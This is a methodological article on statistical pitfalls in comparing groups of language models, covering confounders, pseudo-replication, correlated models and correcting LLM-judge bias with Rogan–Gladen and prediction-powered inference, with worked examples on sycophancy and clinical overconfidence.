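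These defences apply when researchers split models on one variable and compare the groups on another. They don't justify comparing groups on the score that defined them, or treating the two halves as natural types. A scatter plot of both scores, with one point per model, avoids the problem because it shows how strong the relationship is and any real gap between clusters.

### Other differences between the groups

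Groups based on a known property, such as open or closed weights, don't have this circularity. But models aren't assigned to these groups at random, so a difference in scores may be due to a confounder, which is another property that differs between the groups and also affects the scores. Likely confounders include the developer, release date, size, use of a reasoning mode and length of responses.

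*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) shows how much scores can vary among one developer's models. It tested eight versions of Google's Gemini, from three generations, on 350 prompts under three sets of instructions. A Gemini judge scored sycophancy from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more sycophantic responses. With no added instructions, the averages were 1.90 for generation 2.0, 2.64 for 2.5 and 2.01 for 3.0. A group of mostly 2.5 models would therefore look more sycophantic than a group of older or newer ones, however the researchers labelled the groups.

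The effect of size also varied by generation. Over all three sets of instructions, the larger Pro model was 0.23 points more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model in generation 2.5, but the Pro models were 0.07 points less sycophantic in generation 3.0.

Reasoning may matter too. Telling the models to check the user's claims step by step before answering lowered average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.42. But a short instruction to challenge false premises lowered it more, to 1.16, so the improvement may have come from being told to disagree rather than from the reasoning. Neither instruction tests the effect of a built-in reasoning mode, which researchers would have to measure by switching it on and off in the same model.

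Length is harder to interpret. Among 1,200 responses that Keough examined, longer ones tended to score as more sycophantic, with a rank correlation of 0.18 overall and 0.55 for prompts in which the user claims authority. The judge may score responses as more sycophantic because they are long, or long responses may contain more flattery. The correlation was −0.16 for prompts that demanded praise, because the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive, which counts against a simple length bias.

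Even the batch in which researchers collect data can be a confounder. Keough checked the Gemini judge by comparing its scores with those of DeepSeek V3. Gemini's scores were higher by 0.56 points for generation 2.0, 0.50 for 2.5 and only 0.19 for 3.0. The last figure was lower because it combined 109 comparisons from the original batch, with a difference of 0.51, and 200 from a later batch, with a difference of 0.02. Within the original batch, the judge was about equally strict with all three generations, but combining the batches made the judge look more lenient towards its own generation.

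Comparing one model under two conditions removes many of these differences, but not all. Zhicheng Lin's *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027) lists some that remain. For example, the developer may update the model without notice between the two conditions, or one condition may have longer prompts or a different temperature.

The possible influence of a confounder has a limit. If it correlates with the score at r within each group, and the groups differ on it by d_c standard deviations, then on its own it produces

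d = r × d_c

In Petrova and Burden's study, alignment correlated at 0.72 with general capability across models. If the correlation were the same within each group, and closed models were 1.5 standard deviations more capable, capability alone would produce a d of 1.1. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, capability could account for a d of 2 only if the groups differed in capability by at least two standard deviations.

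In psychology, this limit would rule out most confounders because groups of people rarely differ that much, but groups of models often do. For example, one group's models may all be newer than the other's, or their answers may be twice as long.

### Matching, adjustment and comparisons within a developer

Matching means comparing only models that are similar on the confounder, such as open and closed models with nearly equal capability scores. It requires the groups to overlap on that confounder. If only the two strongest open models are as capable as the two weakest closed ones, the matched comparison contains four unusual models and is weak evidence about the rest. Matching also can't balance properties that nobody measured, such as the training data.

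Statistical adjustment uses all the models. It estimates how the score changes with the confounder and subtracts that part. When the confounder and the group label overlap heavily, little information is left to separate their effects. If they correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the adjusted difference is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were unrelated. With ten models and five confounders, hardly any information would remain. Adjustment also assumes that the estimated relationship holds for every model. A single coefficient for size would be wrong for at least one generation of Gemini, since the effect of size changed direction between generations.

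Adjusting a result for another variable can change its sign. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether pairs of models that give less similar responses to open-ended prompts also share fewer wrong answers on benchmarks. They studied 38 models and measured similarity in two ways, by the meaning of the responses and by how well the texts compress together. With only capability held fixed, the correlation between difference in meaning and shared errors was close to zero (−0.02). When they also held the compression measure fixed, it was +0.16. Only about 38% of the variation in meaning remained after this adjustment, so the second figure describes that remainder and not the overall relationship.

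Adjusting for a confounder is less effective when the confounder is recorded in coarse categories. If researchers classify models only as "large" or "small", 36% of the variance in a normally distributed measure of size remains within the two categories, by the same calculation as for the median split. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* notes that dividing a continuous confounder into categories raises the risk of false positives.

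Researchers also have to decide what to adjust for. If flattery makes a response longer, removing the effect of length also removes some of the flattery. Keough suggests fixing the length in the study design instead of correcting for it statistically. This would still change the behaviour under test, because a model with a strict word limit may have no room to flatter.

Comparing models from a single developer removes the effect of whatever that developer does to all its models, such as giving them a common writing style, but other differences remain. Keough's generation 2.0 had no Pro model and generation 3.0 had no Flash-Lite, so a comparison of generations is partly a comparison of sizes. Flash was the only line in all three generations. Its averages over all instructions were 1.43, 1.71 and 1.53, so sycophancy still rose and then partly fell within this one line. Results from one developer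 may not hold for others.

The strongest design changes the property of interest while keeping the model the same. Keough did this by adding instructions, so developer, release date and size can't explain the drop from 2.21 to 1.16. Researchers can't do the same for every property, but they can fine-tune copies of one open model in two different ways, or run the same weights with and without a reasoning mode.

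### Ten models are ten cases

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the unit of observation, which is a single response, from the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing that researchers sample or manipulate independently. In a comparison of several models, the experimental unit is the model. A study with 300 responses from each of ten models therefore has 3,000 observations but only ten experimental units. Treating every response as an independent case is called pseudo-replication.

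Leslie Kish's design effect measures how much information this mistake invents. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *GYROval*, a benchmark of models' cultural values:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of responses in a cluster (for example, all the responses from one model), and ρ is the share of variance that comes from differences between clusters. Dividing the total number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would estimate the average equally precisely.

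In section 2's example, single responses had a standard deviation of 1.5 within a model, and the models' true averages had one of 0.15. That makes ρ = 0.0225/(0.0225 + 2.25) = 0.0099, which looks negligible. For a group of ten models, the results are:

| Responses per model | Total responses | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 1.3 | 233 |
| 300 | 3,000 | 4.0 | 758 |
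| 3,000 | 30,000 | 30.7 | 977 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1,010 |

Increasing the total from 3,000 to 30,000 responses adds the equivalent of only about 220 independent ones. With ten models in the group, the equivalent total can't exceed 1,010, however many responses each model gives. The design effect is 4.0 at 300 responses per model, which is why the confidence interval in section 2 doubled in width when the models counted as the cases.

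Responses also cluster by prompt. Keough collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, about 25 per prompt, and found an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.171. The design effect was 5.15, so the data carried about as much information as 1,716 independent responses, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The differences between generations remained in a test that accounted for the prompts. This supports a conclusion about these eight versions of Gemini on similar prompts, but a general claim about newer generations would rest on only two or three models per generation.

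Which clusters matter therefore depends on the claim. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, and used the prompt as the unit of analysis. After training on bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers in 27.7% of 2,100 responses (95% interval 21.3% to 34.6%). Treating all the responses as independent would have given an interval of about 25.8% to 29.6%. Clustering by prompt is sound for a claim about this one model, but a claim about open-weight models in general would need a sample of such models.

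Some statistical methods correct for clusters but work poorly when there are few of them. Didenko and colleagues warn that with 11 to 20 models, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. They cite a common minimum of about 50 clusters for a widely used correction, cluster-robust standard errors. According to Lin's workflow, these methods become risky at roughly 20 or fewer clusters, depending on the data, and results from fewer than five models should be treated as descriptions of those models only.

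A simpler approach is a t-test on the models' averages. It gives the right error rate if the averages are roughly normal and the models are independent, but models often aren't independent.

### Models with shared origins

Many models descend from other models. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a way to detect this from the models' weights. They tested 21 open-weight models, 12 of them fine-tuned from Llama 2, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. They also traced the layers of Llama 3.2 3B and 1B back to Llama 3.1 8B. The paper counts two models as independent if their training started from separate random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Models that are independent in this sense can still behave in related ways.

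Such relationships can produce a large d for almost any label. Suppose developers' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and versions from the same developer have a standard deviation of 0.1 around its average. If group A consists of five versions from one developer and group B of five from another, the gap between the group averages is typically about 0.34, which gives a d of about 3.4. Researchers could label the groups by country, licence or company size and get the same d, because they would still be comparing the same two developers.

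Adding one more developer to each group helps less than you would expect from the number of models. With these figures, ρ for developers is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. A group of ten models, five from each of two developers, therefore has a design effect of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 and provides about as much information as two independent models.

Models from different developers also resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen among wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links them. More accurate models had more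 errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which would affect these correlations.

Much of this resemblance does not harm a comparison between groups. If the same questions are difficult for all models, both groups lose points on them and the loss cancels. Resemblance becomes a problem when it is stronger within groups than between them. In the leaderboard data, coming from the same company raised models' agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller one, after adjustment for accuracy and other model characteristics. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the larger one. These effects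 are much smaller than the agreement that nearly all models share.

However, wrong answers to exam questions may be a poor guide to other behaviour. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how much they changed each model's output. The rankings from two OpenAI models correlated at 0.44, while those from different model families were almost unrelated. Similarity within a family is the kind that harms comparisons between developers. Researchers should therefore estimate the dependence between models from the behaviour they are studying.

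When they don't have enough models to do that, they can average the versions from each developer and count the developer as one case. They can also leave out one developer at a time and check whether the difference remains. To estimate uncertainty, they can resample whole models or developers instead of responses. Tieman and Markou did this for their 703 pairs of models because each model appeared in 37 pairs.

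### Testing an idea on the data that suggested it

Researchers often notice a pattern in the scores and then look for a property that explains it. Suppose three of the six models from the start of this section are open-weight and three are closed. Even if that label has nothing to do with sycophancy, it has a one in ten chance of exactly separating the top three models from the bottom three. The same is true of any other label that divides the models three and three. If researchers try ten unrelated labels, the chance that at least one separates the models perfectly is 65%, and every perfect separation gives a d of 3.0.

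A p-value calculated after trying several group labels doesn't account for the ones that failed to show a difference. Trying several behaviours, judge prompts, temperatures or cutpoints causes the same problem, and each extra attempt takes little effort with a language model. Lin's review gives the example of a team that tries dozens of prompt formats and temperatures, then reports only the significant result as if it had planned that analysis. Presenting a hypothesis as if it came before the data is called HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known").

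Lin's workflow allows exploring the data, which is still a good way to find hypotheses. It recommends registering a small number of main comparisons in advance and correcting for their number. Researchers should disclose everything else they tried and label it as exploratory. For open-ended exploration, they should report estimates with intervals but not claim statistical significance.

Testing the hypothesis then requires models that played no part in forming it, preferably from other developers, and a label that researchers can assign without looking at the behaviour scores. New prompts for the same six models can show whether their scores were a fluke of the original prompts, but not whether the label matters, because the same three models will have it again. If researchers fix the rubric, judge, prompts and predicted direction beforehand, they can test the hypothesis on the next models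 that developers release.

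## Does checking the judge against people settle the matter?

Human ratings of the same responses are the most direct way to find out whether a judge makes more errors on one group than on another. But as Crayton (2026) notes in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, researchers usually reduce these ratings to one accuracy or agreement figure for the whole study. A single figure can't show whether errors were equally common in each group.

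### Designing the human check

Raters need to know the subject (section 9 describes clinicians' review of a judge that scored overconfidence). They shouldn't know which model wrote a response, which group it belongs to or what the researchers expect to find. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with a language model after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its ability. Before using the model, people who had read an overstated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read an understated one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present, although the description made no difference to the quality of the work. These people were using a model rather than rating transcripts, but a rater who recognises a famous model's name could make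 the same mistake.

Researchers should also hide the judge's score from human raters, because seeing it draws them towards the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict.

The responses that people score should come from every group and every part of the judge's scale. A random sample from well-behaved models may contain hardly any high scores, so researchers often add difficult or high-scoring cases. They then have to weight the results, because the added cases change how accurate the judge appears. In Crayton's study, an automatic scorer had an F1 score of 0.92 on a balanced sample of 288 responses but 0.67 on 550 responses chosen to include many hard cases.

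If several people rate each response, researchers can compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) did this for *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning. Three blind reviewers scored each of 45 case solutions out of 100. The highest and lowest of the three scores were 23.9 points apart on average. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points. A fourth reviewer would have differed from that average by about 13 points, if reviewers' scores are normally distributed.

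Researchers should then report the judge's errors for each group separately. For yes-or-no verdicts, they should report its sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) and its specificity (the share of harmless responses it passes). For scores on a scale, they should report the average difference between the judge's scores and people's scores in each group, with an interval. Small samples are rarely enough. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates, when the rates are about 20% to 30%, takes roughly 292 harmless responses per condition.

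### A false difference behind 85% agreement

Suppose two groups of models each misbehave in 30% of their responses, and the judge catches 90% of these cases in both groups. Its specificity is 0.95 for group A but only 0.70 for group B. For every 1,000 responses from each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 270 | 270 |
| Real cases missed | 30 | 30 |
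| Harmless responses flagged | 35 | 210 |
| Harmless responses passed | 665 | 490 |
| Observed rate of misbehaviour | 30.5% | 48.0% |
| Agreement with the correct labels | 93.5% | 76.0% |

The groups behave identically, but the judge's verdicts put them 17.5 points apart. Across both groups combined, the judge agrees with the correct labels 85% of the time and has a kappa of 0.67, which could easily be mistaken for successful validation. If the judge's specificities for the two groups were swapped, agreement and kappa would stay the same, but group A would look worse by 17.5 points.

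Crayton found a similar distortion in a real comparison. Six models answered questions under six prompts about 180 invented cities, films and scientists, and a scorer measured how often they made unsupported claims. The scorer's false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the prompts. With only 48 responses per prompt, chance could explain that range (p = 0.11).

Stronger evidence comes from 300 model-question pairs that Crayton tested under several follow-up prompts. The scorer measured 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. A reference rater measured an increase of only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Relative to this rater, the scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% CI 1.3 to 12.8), despite its F1 score of 0.92. The reference rater was another language model, Mistral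 Large 3, so it is unclear which of the two was closer to human judgement.

### Correcting each group's rate

Researchers who know a judge's error rates can work back to the true rate with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Applied to the two groups, it gives:

- Group A: (0.305 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.255/0.85 = 0.30
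- Group B: (0.48 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.18/0.60 = 0.30

The false gap disappears only because the correction uses each group's own error rates. If researchers used the overall specificity of 0.825 for both groups, they would get 17.9% for group A and 42.1% for group B. The gap would grow from 17.5 to 24.1 points, because a shared correction divides the gap by Youden's J (0.725 here).

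In the biology questions from Fiedler's study, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and applying the same correction to both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model separately gave a difference close to zero, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points because the judge's J was so low for Gemma's answers.

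A judge's error rates can change even between versions of one system. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three judges on successive versions of coding agents, whose work could be checked by running tests. Correcting the new version's results with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase is noise, since the correction magnifies chance errors as well as bias. In a customer-service test, one judge reversed a nine-point difference because it penalised a procedural habit that did not affect the reference score.

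The correction also adds uncertainty, because researchers have to estimate the error rates. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the variance of a corrected rate as

V = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n responses, θ is the corrected rate, and q₁ and q₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The human-labelled sample contains m₁ responses with misbehaviour and m₀ without. Scoring more responses with the judge shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the number of human labels, and a poor judge makes all three terms larger.

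Suppose that in each group the judge alone scores 3,000 responses. The judge and people both score another 200, and people find misbehaviour in 60 of them. The raw gap between the groups is 17.5 ± 2.4 points, which is precise but wrong. The corrected gap is 0 ± 11.0 points, so a real difference of 10 points in either direction remains possible. Unlimited judge scores would only reduce the margin to ±10.4 points.

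The correction can become useless with fewer labels. Crayton had 48 labels per prompt, and correcting an observed effect of 11.3 points gave 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The correction also fails if the judge flags nothing, as in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch that the judge had passed completely.

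*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to account for uncertainty in a judge's measured accuracy. A model classified pairs of items from different peer reviewers as similar or not, with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94 against human labels. The researchers redrew both rates at random in each of 10,000 resamples of the data, so the final interval reflects how few labels they had. They had to assume that the two rates were constant across all 65,704 pairs.

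Sampling mistakes also distort the corrected rate. If researchers labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses from group A and forgot to weight them, they would estimate a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.89. The corrected rate would be 23% instead of 30%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the judge's average error on the human-labelled responses and subtracts it from the judge's average on the rest:

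estimate = judge's average on unlabelled responses − average of (judge's score − human score) on labelled ones

In group B, the judge flags 48% of the unlabelled responses. Among the 200 labelled responses, the judge flags 96 (48%) and people flag 60 (30%), a difference of 18 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from the judge's rate on the unlabelled responses gives an estimate of 48 − 18 = 30%. The method doesn't require knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and it works for any numerical score, including averages on a five-point rubric.

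A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human average on labelled responses + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled responses − judge's average on labelled ones)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI. Researchers choose the λ that minimises the variance. If the judge is uninformative, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies on the human labels alone.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Rogan–Gladen uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not as direct evidence of how often a group misbehaves. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example, with 95% margins in percentage points.

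| Method | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | 30.5 ± 1.6 | 48.0 ± 1.8 | 17.5 ± 2.4 |
| Human labels alone | 30 ± 6.4 | 30 ± 6.4 | 0 ± 9.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, by group | 30 ± 4.4 | 30 ± 10.1 | 0 ± 11.0 |
| PPI, by group | 30 ± 3.9 | 30 ± 6.6 | 0 ± 7.6 |
| PPI++, by group | 30 ± 3.6 | 30 ± 5.4 | 0 ± 6.5 |

Rogan–Gladen estimates the gap less precisely than the 200 human labels per group do alone. PPI++ estimates it more precisely, and matching its precision with human labels alone would take about 380 per group. All these margins of error assume independent responses, so clustering by model would widen them.

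Real judges don't always save many human labels either. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to beat an estimate from human labels alone, even with unlimited judge scores. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark, though. In Li's comparison of agent versions, adding a judge to 80 human-labelled tasks would narrow the interval by only 5%.

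Li's explanation is that two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the judge has to identify the few on which they differ. If the two versions' results correlate at 0.7 and the judge's errors on one are unrelated to its errors on the other, using the judge improves efficiency only 30% as much for comparing the versions as for estimating a single success rate.

Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen, unlike PPI, stays unbiased when misbehaviour is more or less common in the labelled sample than in the rest, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. This advantage matters when researchers reuse an old labelled set. If they label a fresh random sample from each group, PPI++ is usually the better choice, and Fiedler also found it the most dependable method. PPI++ can still fail with a very poor judge, as it did on the biology questions, where it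 put Gemma 14.9 points ahead with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7, which excluded the true lead of 4.8.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings in which earlier votes influence which models people compare next.

PPI's error term could also show how much of Petrova and Burden's 0.65-point gap the judge might have produced. The judge's average distance of 0.54 points from the human scores implies a standard deviation of about 0.68 if the differences are normally distributed around zero. If the 50 human-rated scenarios were split evenly between closed and open-weight models, they would give an estimate of b_A − b_B with a margin of about ±0.38 points. An estimate near zero would then rule out the possibility that the judge produced the whole gap. With 100 rated responses from each group, the margin would be about ±0.19.

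### The closest match to people gave a smaller effect

Researchers often choose the judge that agrees best with people, but that judge doesn't necessarily give the best estimate of a group difference. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) reanalysed a randomised trial of a literacy programme for 5,494 first- and second-graders in 30 US schools. Trained raters had scored the children's argumentative essays, and their scores gave an effect size of 0.44 for social studies essays. Yang and Wang had eight language models score the essays with the same rubric, then repeated the analysis with the models' scores.

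The effect was positive with all eight judges, but it ranged from 0.19 with Olmo 3 7B to 0.35 with Gemma 3 27B. GPT-OSS 120B had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.73, but showed only a modest effect. Gemma, which showed the largest effect, had a correlation of 0.65.

Random error would tend to produce the opposite order, because it lowers both a model's correlation with people and its standardised effect. The models' errors were therefore probably related to whether a child had taken part in the programme. For example, a model might give too little credit for the particular improvements it produced. Averaging the eight models would not have helped, since every estimate was below the human one.

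Yang and Wang demonstrate the mechanism in a simulation where a drug's true effect on reported side effects is 1.0. Labels from an annotator with 85% accuracy and random errors give an estimate of 0.62. A second annotator is 93.6% accurate but misses 25% of side effects in treated patients and 1% in untreated patients, and its labels give an estimate of 0.37. A third is 93.8% accurate with roughly the reverse pattern, and its labels give 1.43. The least accurate annotator's estimate is closest to the true effect because its errors are unrelated to treatment.

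A second reanalysis looked at economic news on Russian state television. Crowd workers' labels showed that the coverage linked officials to good news more than to bad, but labels from two of the eight models showed the opposite.

### Human and machine text

A judge that agrees with people about human writing may agree with them less about model-written text. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human raters on 20 datasets. Every model agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-generated text. The two kinds of text came from different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

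Agreement was especially poor on safety. On three versions of the DICES safety dataset, GPT-4o had kappas from −0.24 to −0.20, worse than chance. Single human raters also reached only 0.27 to 0.32 against the combined human ratings, on the two versions where this was measured. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current judges.

Nagl and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer judge. GPT-5.4-mini's scores had a correlation with the blind reviewers' scores of 0.76 for human-written legal solutions, half of them written with AI assistance, and 0.64 for solutions written by language models. With 30 human-written and 15 model-written solutions, that difference could easily be due to chance. The judge's grades were also at least as close to the task author's as those of three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, but were further away than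 every reviewer's on model-written ones. All six judges they tested did worse on the model-written solutions.

The study's main comparison of people with and without AI assistance still held up. AI assistance raised scores by 15.7 points under the LLM judge and by about 14 under blind human review of a smaller sample. Recalculating a group difference with human scores checks it more directly than any agreement figure does, though this check used only 15 solutions per condition.

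### Estimating judge effects and model differences together

In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute propose a single regression that estimates both the judge's biases and the differences between evaluated models. It includes human and LLM graders:

φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(model) + β₃(grader, model)

φ is the response's position on a continuous underlying scale, which the analysis divides into the rubric's scores at estimated cutpoints. On a scale from 1 to 10, for example, a φ between the third and fourth cutpoints produces a score of 4. β₁ is the grader's severity, β₂ is the difference between models, and β₃ is how far a grader favours or penalises a particular model. The method is Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a range of plausible values, called a credible interval.

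Researchers can use the group label in the regression in place of the model. Suppose people place group A 0.2 above group B on the underlying scale, while the judge places it 0.9 above. The extra 0.7 is the judge's differential error relative to people, and β₃ captures it. Without β₃, the regression would estimate a single group difference for both kinds of grader. With 3,000 judge scores and 200 human scores per group, that estimate would be about 0.86, close to the judge's 0.9. Adding human scores therefore corrects very little unless researchers also include β₃ and take the group difference from the human scores.

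The regression can also show why graders disagree. Dubois and colleagues simulate scores from the fitted model and calculate Krippendorff's alpha, then repeat this after removing each grader's general severity. If alpha rises sharply, the graders mostly differed in how strict they were. The regression can include further terms for item difficulty or response length. A group comparison needs a term for each evaluated model, to avoid the pseudo-replication described in section 7.

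An interval for β₃ that includes zero doesn't prove that the judge treats the groups alike, because a small human sample almost always produces such an interval. Dubois and colleagues describe a stricter test for differences between graders, and it also suits β₃. Researchers set the limits within which an effect counts as negligible, then check whether the whole credible interval lies inside them. The paper's examples all use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but aren't evidence about real judges.

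### When people disagree

These corrections treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that people agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. But experts often disagree. Nagl and colleagues cite a study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 German law exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.5 points apart on average.

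The remedy for disagreement between human raters depends on its cause. If raters make careless mistakes, averaging scores from more raters helps. If some are stricter than others, having each rater score responses from both groups cancels out their strictness when the groups are compared.

If raters disagree about what counts as sycophancy, their average may represent nobody's view, so researchers can calculate the group difference separately for each rater. If every rater finds a difference in the same direction, the conclusion doesn't depend on settling the definition. Otherwise, researchers should report which definition produces which result. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) addresses this kind of disagreement, and one of its measures compares the whole distribution of human ratings with the judge's.

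Researchers can also count how many labels would have to change to overturn a result. Crayton's two reference raters disagreed on 57 of 1,200 labels. In one comparison, changing 7 of the 600 labels would erase the 2.3-point effect, while erasing a 16.7-point effect in another would take 50 changes.

A judge can agree with people and still be wrong. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and judges may agree because they share a bias. If both score warm responses as more honest, for instance, comparing their scores won't reveal the error. Researchers can test for this bias by writing pairs of responses that make the same false claim, one warmly and one coldly, and seeing whether people or the judge score them differently for honesty.

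## How did one study separate changed behaviour from the judge's threshold?

Human ratings can reveal a judge's errors, but they alone don't show why a difference appeared. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) combined human ratings with a second judge, control prompts and a measure of lost helpfulness to find out how much of one large difference came from the models and how much from the judge.

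The behaviour was unsafe overconfidence, which means giving a definite diagnosis, treatment or plan when the information is insufficient or contradictory, without admitting uncertainty or asking for what is missing. Afrasyab removed or blurred clinical details or left out test results in about 60% of 300 clinical cases. Four models then answered every case twice, once with each of two prompts. The standard prompt asked for an accurate and safe answer. The evidence prompt told the model to list the evidence present and missing, judge whether it was sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it wasn't. The primary judge, GPT-5.4-nano, labelled each answer as unsafe or not.

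It flagged 592 of the 1,200 standard answers (49.3%) and 296 of the 1,200 answers to the evidence prompt (24.7%). The reduction was 24.7 percentage points (95% CI 21.8 to 27.7).

### What pairing removes

This comparison uses the same four models and the same cases under both prompts, so developer, size, training, capability and case difficulty can't explain the difference. In an interim analysis, the two prompts had mostly been run on different cases, so Afrasyab collected the paired data to remove that problem.

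Pairing also reduces noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. For researchers to tell two models apart, the scores must differ by about 11 points if they ignore the pairing, about 8 if they compare answers question by question, and 2 to 4 if they also average repeated answers. In Afrasyab's data, the judge flagged only the standard answer in 348 pairs and only the evidence-prompt answer in 52. Those counts give a margin of error of ±3.0 points, compared with ±3.7 if the two sets of answers were unrelated.

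This margin applies to the four models tested, and the prompt affected them very differently:

| Model | Flagged, standard prompt | Flagged, evidence prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | 43.0 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | 30.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | 19.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 points |

For a claim about clinical models in general, the observations are the four models' reductions, and their 95% interval runs from about 0 to 50 points. The standardised effect also depends on whether the observations are pairs or models. Lakens's d_z, the version for paired data, is 0.47 across the 1,200 pairs and 1.6 across the four models.

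### Would another judge find the same change?

To test whether the result depended on the judge, Afrasyab had Claude Sonnet 5 label the same answers with the same rubric. With Sonnet's labels, the reduction was 13.1 points. The primary judge's differential error (see section 1) was 11.6 points relative to Sonnet.

Both judges labelled 3,534 answers, including those from an extra set of cases with contradictory evidence. They agreed on 67%, with a kappa of only 0.19. The primary judge alone flagged 1,147 answers, and Sonnet alone flagged 15.

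These figures imply that the primary judge flagged about 39% of the answers and Sonnet about 7%. In the main comparison, Sonnet must therefore have flagged between 13% and 17% of the standard answers and no more than about 4% of the others. The reduction under Sonnet was thus smaller in percentage points but larger as a proportion, since the rate fell by at least three quarters, compared with exactly half under the primary judge. Afrasyab describes the effect as "nearly halved" under Sonnet, which is true only in percentage points.

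A difference in threshold could produce this pattern. A judge that flags even mild overconfidence will flag more answers at the start, and it will still flag some that the prompt has improved. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges were similarly accurate, but on items where judges nearly agreed, the share of errors that were too lenient ranged from 0% for some judges to 100% for another.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparing judges at their default thresholds can make the worse judge look better. It recommends asking each judge for a graded score and varying the cutoff. Afrasyab's judges gave only yes-or-no labels, so nobody can redo the comparison that way.

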